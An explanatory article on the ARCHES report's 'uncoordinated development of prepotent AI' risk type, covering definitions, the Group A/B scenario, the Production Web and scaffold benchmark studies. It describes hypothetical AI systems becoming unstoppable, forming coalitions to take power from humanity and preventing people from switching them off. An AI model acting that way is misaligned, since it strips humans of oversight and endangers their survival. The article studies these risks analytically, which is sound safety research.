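# Uncoordinated Development of Prepotent AI: A Risk Type in ARCHES (Critch and Krueger, 2020)

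## What is prepotent AI, and when does it threaten human survival?

Uncoordinated development of prepotent AI is a hypothetical path to human extinction in which an artificial intelligence (AI) that humanity can neither stop nor survive comes into use without any single development team being responsible for it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), lists it first among five ways such an AI might arrive and labels it Type 1a. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Their report relates 29 directions of AI research to the risk of human extinction and considers the harm each direction might do. It is conceptual and contains no experiments or forecasts. Its intended readers are researchers who already worry about extinction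 and want to start technical work on it.

Critch and Krueger give a reason to look for extinction risks in human technology rather than in nature. No natural event has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, therefore puts the chance for the next century at 1/(100 + 2), or about 1%. They call this use of the rule naive, but conclude that if humanity does die out within a century, human activity will almost certainly have triggered it.

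### Prepotence

"Prepotent" is an old word for very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would change the world at least as much as humans have so far, including through farming and industry. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse that change, even if they all agreed that it should end. Altering the change does not count as stopping it, so people might keep some influence over what a prepotent AI does to the planet.

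The unanimity test excludes the many harmful processes that continue only because people disagree about ending them. Humanity could stop burning fossil fuels if everyone agreed to, so the fossil-fuel economy is not unstoppable in this sense, even if negotiations fail. Likewise, a network of AI systems is not prepotent if people could jointly switch it off but never agree to do so. On his web page presenting *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotent AI more loosely, as AI that is "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort. Far more systems would fit this description than the formal definition.

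Could anyone build such a thing? Critch and Krueger answer "probably yes", since they see no reason why a product of random evolution should mark the physical limit of control over an environment. They name three capabilities that might be enough:

- Technological autonomy is the capability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. An AI with this capability could build prepotent successors, or it could expand its own industry in a way that humans cannot contend with, much as other animals cannot contend with human industry.
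- Replication speed is the capability to self-copy and consume the Earth's resources too fast for civilization to intervene. The comparison here is with a virus that kills a large organism. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem.
- Social acumen is the capability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's words did much to bring about the Holocaust.

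These analogies suggest that prepotent AI is possible, but not that it is likely, and they involve AIs with very different abilities. Outdoing all the world's leading scientists together is close to what most people would call superhuman intelligence. The virus analogy better supports Critch's claim that prepotence is "weaker" than human-level AI or superintelligence, meaning that an AI could be prepotent without reaching either. A human-level AI is not necessarily prepotent, since one running on a single computer with a working off switch would not be.

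Prepotent AI is related to two older terms. "Transformative AI", a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, corresponds roughly to the condition about impact alone, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that humans cannot stop. "Superintelligence" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but as Critch and Krueger read him, the argument assumes that the AI behaves roughly like a rational agent pursuing goals. They want to avoid that assumption. This matters for Type 1a because many separate products from separate companies need not resemble an agent with a goal. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on their work, adds that a superintelligence is arguably an existential risk only if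 it is also prepotent.

### What counts as one AI system

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and so may their creators. In Critch and Krueger's most extreme example, rival teams build AI systems that go to war with each other and leave the Earth uninhabitable. They treat the warring systems as a single aggregate system, which humanity fails to survive.

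Critch and Krueger use "multiple AI systems" to mean units that are operationally separated, meaning that each has fast connections between its own sensors, processors and actuators but comparatively slow connections to the other units. By this definition a fleet of delivery robots is many systems, though for other purposes it can be counted as one. Both views are useful, but Critch and Krueger warn that treating the fleet as a single agent hides the hard problem of dividing responsibilities among its members.

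Any group of machines can be treated as one collection, and a large enough collection will have a large effect on the world. However large it is, the collection is prepotent only if even a united humanity could not switch off every unit in time, for example because the units replace one another faster than people can shut them down.

The idea that a collective can have powers none of its members has is no longer unusual. The central hypothesis of *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first emerge as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills. The general intelligence would then belong mainly to the group, as it might in a corporation. Such a patchwork could be generally intelligent without being prepotent, or the reverse, because prepotence concerns whether anyone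 can stop it.

### Misalignment, deployment and extinction

An unstoppable transformation might in principle be good, so Critch and Krueger separately define misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They also call it "unsurvivable" AI. Any unsurvivable AI is prepotent, because humans could survive a change they could stop or reverse.

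An AI is usually called "misaligned" if it fails to act in accordance with somebody's values. Critch and Krueger use a narrower definition, based on human extinction, because people disagree about what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with all of humanity, while almost everyone agrees that an uninhabitable world would be bad. As *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* points out, this definition excludes some very bad outcomes. It would not cover the permanent subjugation of a surviving humanity.

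ARCHES acknowledges that its definition leaves open what it means for a system to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. For example, if system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable, the definition doesn't settle whether A brought that about. Anyone claiming that a particular system is safe would have to answer this question first, and it is harder to answer when dozens of systems from different makers have each contributed to the outcome.

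A deployment event, in their vocabulary, happens either when somebody puts a dangerous technology into use or when a technology already in use becomes dangerous. The events fall in a fixed order, though two or all three may coincide:

$$T_{\text{trans}} \le T_{\text{prep}} \le T_{\text{MPAI}}$$

At $T_{\text{trans}}$ a transformative AI is in use and a vast change to the Earth will follow, but people might still stop or reverse the change. From $T_{\text{prep}}$ onward they can at most steer it. After $T_{\text{MPAI}}$ they can no longer prevent their own extinction, though they may live for some time. The AI itself need not change at any of these points, and a deployment event can occur without anyone launching a system that day. For example, Critch and Krueger describe a conflict between humans that destroys so much of their capacity to cope that a system they could previously have survived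 becomes an MPAI.

Critch and Krueger also describe "extinctive" AI, a category between prepotent AI and MPAI in which humanity dies out although it could have prevented this at every point until the end. They set the category aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent AI would be unsurvivable by default. That seems a little hasty for Type 1a, because a failure to coordinate can lead people into an outcome they could have avoided. Some scenarios of uncoordinated development may be extinctive for most of their course and become unsurvivable only near the end, if at all.

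Critch and Krueger use "delegation" to mean humans handing tasks to AI systems, and they classify it by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of systems. Single/single delegation involves one stakeholder and one system, single/multi one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single several stakeholders sharing one system, and multi/multi several of each. A company or government can count as a single stakeholder if it is organized enough to act like one person. They prefer "delegation" to "alignment" because it is unclear whether several systems are aligned when each serves its own user or only when their combined effect is acceptable. This distinction underlies Critch's view, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's notes to an interview with him, that the most likely source of existential risk is the side effects of many AIs and many stakeholders competing.

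### The Human Fragility Argument

The definition of prepotence does not mention death, so Critch and Krueger rely on what they call the Human Fragility Argument to get from "unstoppable" to "unsurvivable".

ARCHES bases its argument on human physiology. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, tolerable temperatures, air pressure and radiation, and an absence of many poisons. Machines need much less, and already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth on a global scale in ways nobody could stop. Its first effects might be harmless, but many kinds of change, if they keep compounding, eventually move one of these conditions outside the range humans can survive. Each particular way this could happen may be improbable, but there are many, and any one of them would be enough to cause disaster. Critch and Krueger conclude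 that humans would probably not survive a prepotent AI deployed without any effort to make it safe, and that more coordinated effort would lower the risk by an amount nobody can yet calculate.

To illustrate how many separate risks can combine into a high total risk, suppose survival depends on 20 conditions and the transformation has a 10% chance of violating each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 hold is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one fatal violation is about 88%. Much of this result depends on the assumption of independence. If the AI's own operation depended on healthy human workers, for instance, the conditions would tend to be met together.

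The danger from prepotent AI must come from changes that compound and that nobody can correct. The scale of the change alone doesn't show that humanity would die out, because prepotence is measured against humanity's own transformation of the Earth, which humanity has survived so far.

The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from counting possible worlds to estimating a probability. Even if most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, a prepotent AI would probably do so only if the process that produces it pays little regard to which states are livable. Critch and Krueger supply this premise by imagining an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system and comparing it with an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But real AI systems are not arbitrarily generated. Their developers need a habitable planet too, train the systems on human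 tasks, and tend to withdraw the ones that hurt customers.

The argument can work without assuming randomness. People built industry on purpose to serve human needs, yet Critch and Krueger note that human-driven changes to the Earth already have the potential to destroy the species as a side effect. Customers choose products for what they do this year, not for their effect on the atmosphere in two centuries. The argument needs only the weaker premise that the pressures shaping the AI neglect at least one condition of human survival and that nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Whether actual AI development fits that description depends on companies, governments and engineers, and reasoning about physical needs such as oxygen can't settle it.

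Critch and Krueger largely accept this. They write that the odds depend on the distribution from which a prepotent AI would be drawn, and that this distribution depends on how much effort humanity puts into coordinated safety work. They don't say how much effort would be enough, and they cite evidence on both sides. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex, tightly coupled systems. Research on "high reliability organizations", such as air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, suggests that good management can keep hazardous systems running for decades without a disaster. But a prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely, and even a 0.1% yearly chance of fatal failure leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) used much stronger wording in its announcement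 of the report, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), which called the threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable".

Given so much uncertainty, Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should risk building prepotent AI instead of building highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent. In a podcast interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch says more bluntly that human frailty implies "don't make prepotent AI."

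One objection is that a rule against prepotent AI may be unworkable. It would have to hold everywhere and forever, and anything that could enforce it that thoroughly would itself be unstoppable, and so prepotent. The unanimity test partly answers this, because a ban or an inspectorate is not unstoppable if humanity could end it whenever everyone wished to. But a ban that is weak enough to be repealed may also be easy to evade. Type 1a adds another difficulty. When prepotence arises only from the combination of several teams' work, there may be no team that knows it is building prepotent AI and could act on advice not to.

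## How could several teams create a prepotent AI that no one team is responsible for?

Critch and Krueger classify MPAI deployment events by what the developers did, knew and wanted, because they were writing for AI developers. Their classification is a series of questions, and an event belongs to the first type whose question gets the answer yes:

- Type 1a, uncoordinated MPAI development: did no single team have primary responsibility for developing the technology?
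- Type 1b, unrecognized prepotence: did the team fail to see, before the technology was both deployed and prepotent, that it was or would become prepotent?
- Type 1c, unrecognized misalignment: did the team fail to see that humanity could not survive the technology?
- Type 1d, involuntary deployment: did the event happen without the team's permission, for example through theft or an accidental release?
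- Type 1e, voluntary deployment: this covers every remaining case, in which the team allowed the event out of indifference, malice or confusion.

Types 1b to 1e all depend on what "the team" knew or permitted, so they require a single team. If two companies' products jointly became an MPAI and only one company saw this coming, there would be no single answer to whether the developers recognized the danger. Asking about responsibility first avoids this problem by assigning such cases to Type 1a. Critch and Krueger add that Type 1a may also be the better description whenever developers are too poorly coordinated to have a clear consensus about whether their technology will be prepotent or misaligned.

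These five types make up Tier 1. Tier 2 consists of four social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely: unsafe development races (2a), economic displacement of humans (2b), human enfeeblement (2c) and impaired discussion of existential safety (2d). Critch and Krueger link three of them to Type 1a. Races, in which competing teams neglect safety to get ahead, raise the risk of all five Tier 1 types. Enfeebled people, who have grown physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them, might mismanage the hazardous technologies they inherit. This raises the risk of every type except voluntary deployment. Economic displacement has the closest link, because its extreme form is itself a Type 1a event. Critch and Krueger do not link impaired discussion to a particular Tier 1 type, though teams would surely find it hard to coordinate over a danger they could not discuss honestly.

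### Group A and Group B

In the main example of Type 1a, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online service for developing machine-learning models. The system isn't yet prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Critch and Krueger don't say what the ability is, but this step is easier to imagine for software that manages machine-learning work, since it would probably have access to new algorithms and to computers to run them on.

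The deployment event happens when A's system acquires the ability, which may be well after A launched the system and B published the algorithm. In the simplest version of the story, A was right that its system was not prepotent, and B was right that its algorithm did nothing until somebody ran it, but neither had studied the combination. Any safety work at A concerned a system without the new ability, and B had no system to align. Because nobody had made a coordinated effort to align the result with human survival, it is relatively likely to be unsurvivable if the Human Fragility Argument is sound.

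Critch and Krueger allow that some members of each group might have known that an MPAI could result, and that each group's own incentives might still have favored continuing. They compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon for local economic reasons, even though the combined effect is potentially dangerous.

The comparison fits the incentives better than it fits the way the harm builds up. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, so the harm grows with the total and any country can reduce it a little by acting alone. A's system and B's algorithm are more like two chemicals that are harmless until they mix, so there may be no gradual worsening to serve as a warning. But withholding either the system or the algorithm would prevent the whole disaster, at least until someone else supplied it.

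Critch and Krueger use the phrase "AI pollution" for the longer-term version of the problem. They call for respected assessments of whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could combine to yield an MPAI. They warn that without such assessments, the world could accumulate AI pollution that might eventually "precipitate or constitute" one. The accumulated technology could precipitate an MPAI just by supplying what some system was missing, or systems already in use could constitute one if together they became unstoppable and unsurvivable. The word "pollution" is apt because published code is hard to recall, so B's algorithm would still be available to a system that somebody else deployed ten years later. If the public stock already contained nineteen of twenty necessary ingredients, it would be odd to put all the blame on whoever published the twentieth.

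Whether Group A counts as responsible depends on how much responsibility is required, and Critch and Krueger are inconsistent about this. Their decision tree branches on whether a single team was "primarily" responsible, but their description of Type 1a says that no team is "solely" responsible. Hardly any AI developer is solely responsible for its product, since nearly all rely on other people's published methods, software and chips. If "solely" were the test, Type 1a would include almost every MPAI and leave the other types nearly empty.

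"Primarily" is the more useful test, but it makes the main example doubtful, because A built the system, deployed it and let it adopt outside code, while B only published an algorithm. If A is primarily responsible, the same events fit Type 1b, which includes systems that become prepotent after deployment because their developers weren't paying enough attention. They might also fit Type 1d, which includes systems that become MPAI because their developers set up too few controls on later interactions. Critch and Krueger seem aware of the difficulty, since they write only that "one could argue" that neither group was solely responsible. A clearer example would have ten groups that each supply one of ten necessary abilities.

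### Economies, wars and coalitions

The self-sustaining machine economy is a clearer case of shared responsibility. Idealistic people first set up autonomous corporations, which run without humans, to make industries such as finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations might later take up mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. If these corporations outcompete all human institutions and can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses its trade leverage because it has nothing they need. Critch and Krueger, who trace the idea to Alan Turing in 1951, argue that this could make the machine economy as a whole prepotent. The economy's waste and use of resources would then endanger people by default. The leading corporations could prevent this by jointly providing something like social assistance and environmental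 protection, but they would need a reason to do so that did not depend on what humans produce.

No single decision-maker deploys such an economy, so it counts as Type 1a. Unlike in the case of A and B, no party supplies an ability that another lacks, and no individual corporation has to become prepotent. The change is also slow and visible. Critch and Krueger say that many people would find an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming bleak, but that it would not yet be a global threat to human survival.

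The weakest step is the one from lost trade leverage to prepotence. People with nothing to sell can still pass laws, cut power lines and send in soldiers. To be unstoppable, the economy would also have to withstand these actions, and the scenario includes no explanation of how it would.

The war between rival teams' AI systems, mentioned earlier, differs from both cases because the teams are enemies who know about each other, and their systems neither share abilities nor cooperate. Critch and Krueger classify such a war as Type 1a if the warring teams developed the systems, but as Type 1e if one team recognized that its involvement would make the war unsurvivable.

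Strictly, the decision tree in ARCHES rules out that exception. It reaches Type 1e only if a single team was primarily responsible, and a war involves several teams whatever one of them knows. The best fix is probably to count a team as primarily responsible when it knowingly turns a survivable war into an unsurvivable one. Answering the tree's first question would then require looking at what each team knew.

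AI systems could also take power from humanity by forming a coalition. If everyone expects the coalition, but human institutions fail to work together to stop it, Critch and Krueger call the result "a 1a or 1d". A warning about what their products could do together might have saved A and B, but a warning would add nothing here because everyone already expects the coalition.

Coalitions also show that Type 1a depends on the number of responsible teams, not the number of AI systems. Critch and Krueger describe a group of AI systems, possibly all serving one institution, that unexpectedly cooperate well enough to bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations. They class this case as unrecognized prepotence, Type 1b. If the systems had come from a dozen companies, the case would be Type 1a, even if they behaved in exactly the same way.

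### What Type 1a includes and leaves out

Type 1a includes cases where careful companies would each have refused to release the final product on their own. It also includes cases where reckless companies would each have deployed the whole product without hesitation, provided that none was primarily responsible for it. A warning might be enough to stop the careful companies, but it would do little to stop the reckless ones. Evidence that developers behave responsibly is therefore much more relevant to some Type 1a scenarios than to others.

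The definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of losing control. By the unanimity test, a slow drift toward dependence on machines doesn't count while people could still halt it together, so most of the story of the machine economy takes place before any Type 1a event. If people could still halt the economy right to the end, the AI would be extinctive but not prepotent, and the disaster would fall outside Type 1a. It would be hard to tell when such an economy had become prepotent, because that depends on what would happen if everyone on Earth tried to stop it, which is unlikely to be tested.

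Another uncertainty is whether safety training in the components would survive their combination. Even if no one coordinated to align the combined system, individual groups may have tried to make their own systems safe. Group A, for instance, might have trained its system to ask permission before modifying itself. That training could prevent the upgrade, or it could persist afterwards and keep the more capable system safe.

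Critch and Krueger give several reasons not to count on this. They warn that methods which work on weaker systems may create a false sense of security about stronger ones. For example, switching off a faulty machine is a good safety measure until society depends on it to distribute food, or until it can stop people from switching it off. They also point out that actions that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. One sick doctor can stay at home without putting patients at risk, but all the doctors in a hospital can't do so on the same day. Similarly, a pilot's normal takeoff becomes very dangerous if air traffic controllers around the world are on strike.

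The examples concern the shutdown of groups of AI systems, but the point applies more widely. Engineers test the parts of a bridge and also calculate how the forces on it combine. Without some equivalent for AI, a good safety record for A's system would be weak evidence of how it would behave with B's algorithm. This is a reason to doubt that the combination would be safe, but it doesn't show that it would be dangerous. How likely the A and B story is to end in extinction depends heavily on how well safety training generalizes to new abilities, an empirical question that the scenario leaves open.

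### Later versions of the idea

On 31 March 2021, Critch published the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, written with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. It describes several scenarios of human extinction that no single human or machine causes. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out regardless of which participants carry out which steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up.

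The essay's main story, the "Production Web", is a more detailed version of the machine economy. Competing firms sell software that first helps managers and then replaces them. Companies that automate more can negotiate and deliver faster, so the others have to follow. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade with one another and eventually need nothing from outside. By the time people are certain that this is bad for them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being left behind. The ending is the same in every version because competition rewards whoever produces faster.

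Critch explains this outcome in two ways. One, which is close to the definition of Type 1a, is that many agents each played a significant role and none was primarily responsible. The other is that the competitive pressure itself was the cause. Critch considers the two explanations compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but emphasizing the pressure changes what would count as a remedy. Stopping either Group A or Group B would have prevented their disaster for a while. In the Production Web, aligning or shutting down one company would achieve little, because another would take over its role.

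The story doesn't show that well-aligned systems would lead to the same result. The companies' objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" tuned to produce successful business practices, so their AI systems may not reliably serve the owners from the start. That alone could explain much of what goes wrong.

A faster version of the Production Web is closer to the case of A and B. On Day 1, a company releases open-source software for automated bargaining. Other developers use it to build organizations that run entirely on software, and by Day 60 there are dozens. Many of them then use open-source machine-learning techniques to start their own AI research programs and gain further abilities. This is roughly how AI pollution would work, with each public release becoming part of systems that the people who released it don't control.

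In *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell kept the question about responsibility at the top of a new decision tree. Their Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", covers cases in which no unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for the technology. The remaining types cover AI whose impact is bigger or worse than its creators expected, harm that the creators knowingly tolerate, and use as a weapon by criminals or states. Critch and Russell explain that these types all refer to the creators' intentions, so Type 1 covers cases in which the creators have no common intention.

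The new taxonomy covers any harm to society as a whole, not only extinction. One example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, so nothing prepotent was involved by the ARCHES definition. The crash is good evidence that independently built systems can cause a large, sudden harm that none of their makers planned, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such harm could become unstoppable.

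Critch and Russell also extend the idea from developing a technology to using it. In one of their stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people from public information. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft, while the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. More arrests follow, and the algorithm learns from them to make still worse predictions about the same people. No one coordinated how employers and the police used the algorithm, but one group of scientists may have built all of it, so the case would be an awkward fit for a category about uncoordinated development.

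Their retelling of the Production Web is less clear about whether people could stop the web. At one point humanity can't stop the companies from operating, yet the story ends with humanity trying to agree on when and how to physically shut them down. In the best case it succeeds, but the shutdown causes decades of economic hardship and possibly famine. If a shutdown is still possible, the web isn't yet prepotent, and the story is about a failure to agree. That distinction matters less in a taxonomy of harms to society than in ARCHES.

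The patchwork AGI described in *Distributional AGI Safety* works like A and B, with separate systems supplying each other's missing skills. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures, another run the analysis, and a coordinating agent put the results together. General intelligence could build up gradually in a network of such agents, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces better software for dividing up the work. The network might not need a coordinator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another. The paper warns that people might not immediately recognize that general intelligence had emerged, and that accountability is hard to trace when many parties have contributed.

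The threshold here is general intelligence, not prepotence. The paper distinguishes between patchworks that someone builds on purpose, whose developers could in principle include safeguards, and those that emerge spontaneously, which it considers particularly important to study. This distinction is close to the reason for separating Type 1a from the other types. But the paper also notes that the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model, which would make it easier for them to work together. If most of them were, the company that trained the model might be primarily responsible for whatever the network became, and the case would no longer be Type 1a.

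## Would teams and governments fail to prevent it?

For a Type 1a event to happen, several teams must hold parts of a dangerous technology and fail to manage them together. Critch and Krueger give a reason to expect several teams, which they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose one stakeholder has learned to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system. They argue that incentives will probably soon exist for more people to share control of that system, and for more systems like it to appear. They describe four ways this could happen:

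- Outsiders notice how much influence the system has and try to own it or share control of it.
- The creators disagree about how to use it. They may never have discussed this if they didn't expect to succeed, and high stakes can split a group that used to act as one.
- The creators sell copies.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and reproduce its capabilities.

The thesis is about incentives, which could be overridden if a government seized the system or if the creators used their lead to stop anyone else from catching up. Critch doubts that a team could stop others this way. According to a listener's notes on the 2020 podcast interview, posted by Maxwell in *John Maxwell's Shortform*, Critch thinks that people resist such a concentration of power and that a team with this plan would struggle to recruit.

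The thesis has held up well for commercial AI. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes businesses that spread their work over hundreds of models from dozens of providers. It is less clear that the same would happen with a nearly prepotent system, which a state might treat more like a weapon than a product.

### Precedents for success and failure

Having many parties involved is not a disaster if they can work together. Critch and Krueger give an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether they would.

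In the optimistic view, people with powerful AI systems would coordinate by ordinary political means, either to avoid building prepotent AI or to keep it safe. They would not need technical solutions for multi/multi delegation in advance. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Another is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy but maintains the internet's technical standards through "rough consensus and running code".

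Neither precedent is very close to Type 1a. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough that a treaty reached after 14 years was still useful, but an AI system that picks up a missing ability from published code might give no such warning. Internet standards are even easier to agree on, because a network operator that ignores them mostly cuts itself off, whereas an AI team may gain customers by neglecting safety.

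The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to use such systems safely together unless somebody had prepared technical solutions. Critch and Krueger's examples are the 2010 flash crash and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas. These aren't close matches either, because neither was unstoppable, as prepotence requires. People reversed the crash, and the governments could have ended the war at any time if they had all agreed to. But the war shows that governments can continue with a disaster for years even when everyone can see it.

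Critch and Krueger imagine that ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously. But if the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could ruin the environment very quickly. Rapid political change might also tempt people to seize power by force. Regulators would presumably think faster too, so much would depend on whether they sped up as much as the industries they regulate.

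Critch and Krueger don't try to settle which view is right. They take what they call a precautionary view, that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the results. This is a good argument for preparing even if failure is fairly unlikely, but it isn't evidence that teams and governments will fail.

### Why a team might release something that could kill its own members

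A team that causes human extinction dies too, but self-preservation may not be enough to prevent this. Critch and Krueger quote Matheny's 2007 paper on extinction risk, which describes such risks as market failures because individuals get no perceptible benefit from what they spend on reducing them. ARCHES doesn't include a calculation of this problem, but some invented numbers show how it could arise.

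Suppose a team gains 1 unit from releasing its technology and loses 1,000 units if a catastrophe follows. If it believes that the release adds a probability $p$ of catastrophe, and it considers only itself, it will release when

$$1 > 1{,}000\,p, \quad\text{that is, when } p < 0.1\%.$$

If the loss to everyone is 1,000,000 units, the break-even risk for humanity as a whole is only 0.0001%. A team that correctly put the added risk at 0.05% would still release, even though the expected loss to everyone is 500 units. Benefits to other people narrow the gap between the team's break-even risk and humanity's but don't close it. If the release were worth 100 units to the world, humanity's break-even risk would be 0.01%, still a tenth of what the team would accept.

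The example assumes a selfish team. People who cared about everyone else as much as themselves would use the stricter limit, and many developers do care about others. But even they may misjudge $p$. A team that expects a rival to release something equivalent next month anyway may decide that its own release adds almost no risk, and all its rivals can reason the same way at the same time.

A team that doesn't know about another team's work may estimate the risk of the combination at zero. It would then release its system no matter how much it stood to lose. Making the team pay for the whole world's losses would lower the highest risk it would accept from 0.1% to 0.0001%, but this wouldn't change its decision, because its estimate would still be below the limit. To prevent the release, the team would have to know what others were building, or somebody else who knew would have to step in.

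### The dispute over company incentives

Critch argues that companies will have strong reasons to solve single/single alignment, because an AI product that doesn't do what its user wants is hard to sell. They don't have the same commercial incentive to prevent harm from interactions, and in the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch discussed how responsibility for such risks gets spread among many people. An everyday example is a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody filed the right authorization form. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the form or warned the patient. Because several people are partly to blame, no one in particular is responsible for preventing the next such bill.

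Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was less worried about this in 2020. Shah replied that governance, regulation and national security institutions already try to deal with harm from interactions, especially harm that could plausibly cause extinction.

Shah estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from a failure to align AI systems with what their users intend, assuming no extra work by people motivated by the long-term future. Other estimates Shah had heard ranged from under 1% to 80%. Shah was inclined to give a similar probability to the risks from interactions and wider social change, whereas Critch considered those risks far more likely than alignment failure to cause extinction. Shah's second estimate covers much more than Type 1a, including nuclear instability and lasting authoritarianism.

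Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, rejected Critch's premise and did not expect economic incentives to solve single/single alignment well enough or soon enough. Shah agreed and said this was where the 10% came from.

Krueger also doubted that institutions could keep up with rapid technological progress, and pointed out that they were already failing on climate change. Shah conceded that this counted against the optimistic position, though perhaps less than Krueger thought. Shah's main evidence was that American institutions provide roads, water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war. When Krueger asked what would happen if everyone woke up a million times smarter, Shah accepted that nearly all the arguments for optimism depend on there being no such sudden jump, though they don't depend on progress staying at its current pace.

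This last point seems decisive. Institutions that learn from accidents can handle many kinds of interaction if the early accidents are survivable and leave enough time to respond. If Krueger is right about company incentives, Type 1a is more dangerous than Critch's account implies, because the interacting systems may already be badly aligned with their own users.

### How much outsiders can add to a released model

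Group A's system became prepotent by incorporating an algorithm that Group B had published. Researchers can measure a smaller version of this effect by testing how much more a released model can do when someone else adds to it. The usual addition is a "scaffold", software around the model that breaks up tasks, supplies tools and checks answers without changing the model.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had various AI models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The test had 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its scaffold before the researchers ran the full test. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% unaided and 76% over 57 runs with scaffolds. Every run with a scaffold beat the unaided score, and the best reached 91%.

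GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68% with scaffolds it wrote for itself and 86% with scaffolds written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting. One company's model thus made another company's model far more accurate, though the researchers combined the two deliberately.

Much of the improvement came from handing work to ordinary code. On one of the four question sets, the best scaffolds used rules that answered every question correctly. The small model did not get better at reasoning, but that matters little for Type 1a, which depends on the ability of the combined system. A more serious limitation is that the builders knew what kind of question to expect. Scaffolds also helped a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, less. Its average score rose from 76% to 87%, but its scores fell on two of the four sets.

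Unfortunately, scaffolds don't always matter less for better models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that they would, then tested three scaffolds on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The 139 questions required skills such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with one scaffold and 84% with another. This was the largest gap for any model, even though Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's most capable model in the study. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same questions was only 6 points.

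The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault in Anthropic's service, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The lowest-scoring scaffold also had different tools, so Starace can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the scaffold's structure, though outsiders can supply both the tools and the structure.

Third parties sometimes get more out of a model than its developer does. In late 2025, a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test. The best commercial model on its own scored 37.6%. *Beyond raw intelligence* (TechTalks, 2025) reports that Google's enhanced version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% and cost more than twice as much per puzzle as Poetiq's system. Newer models have since beaten all these scores.

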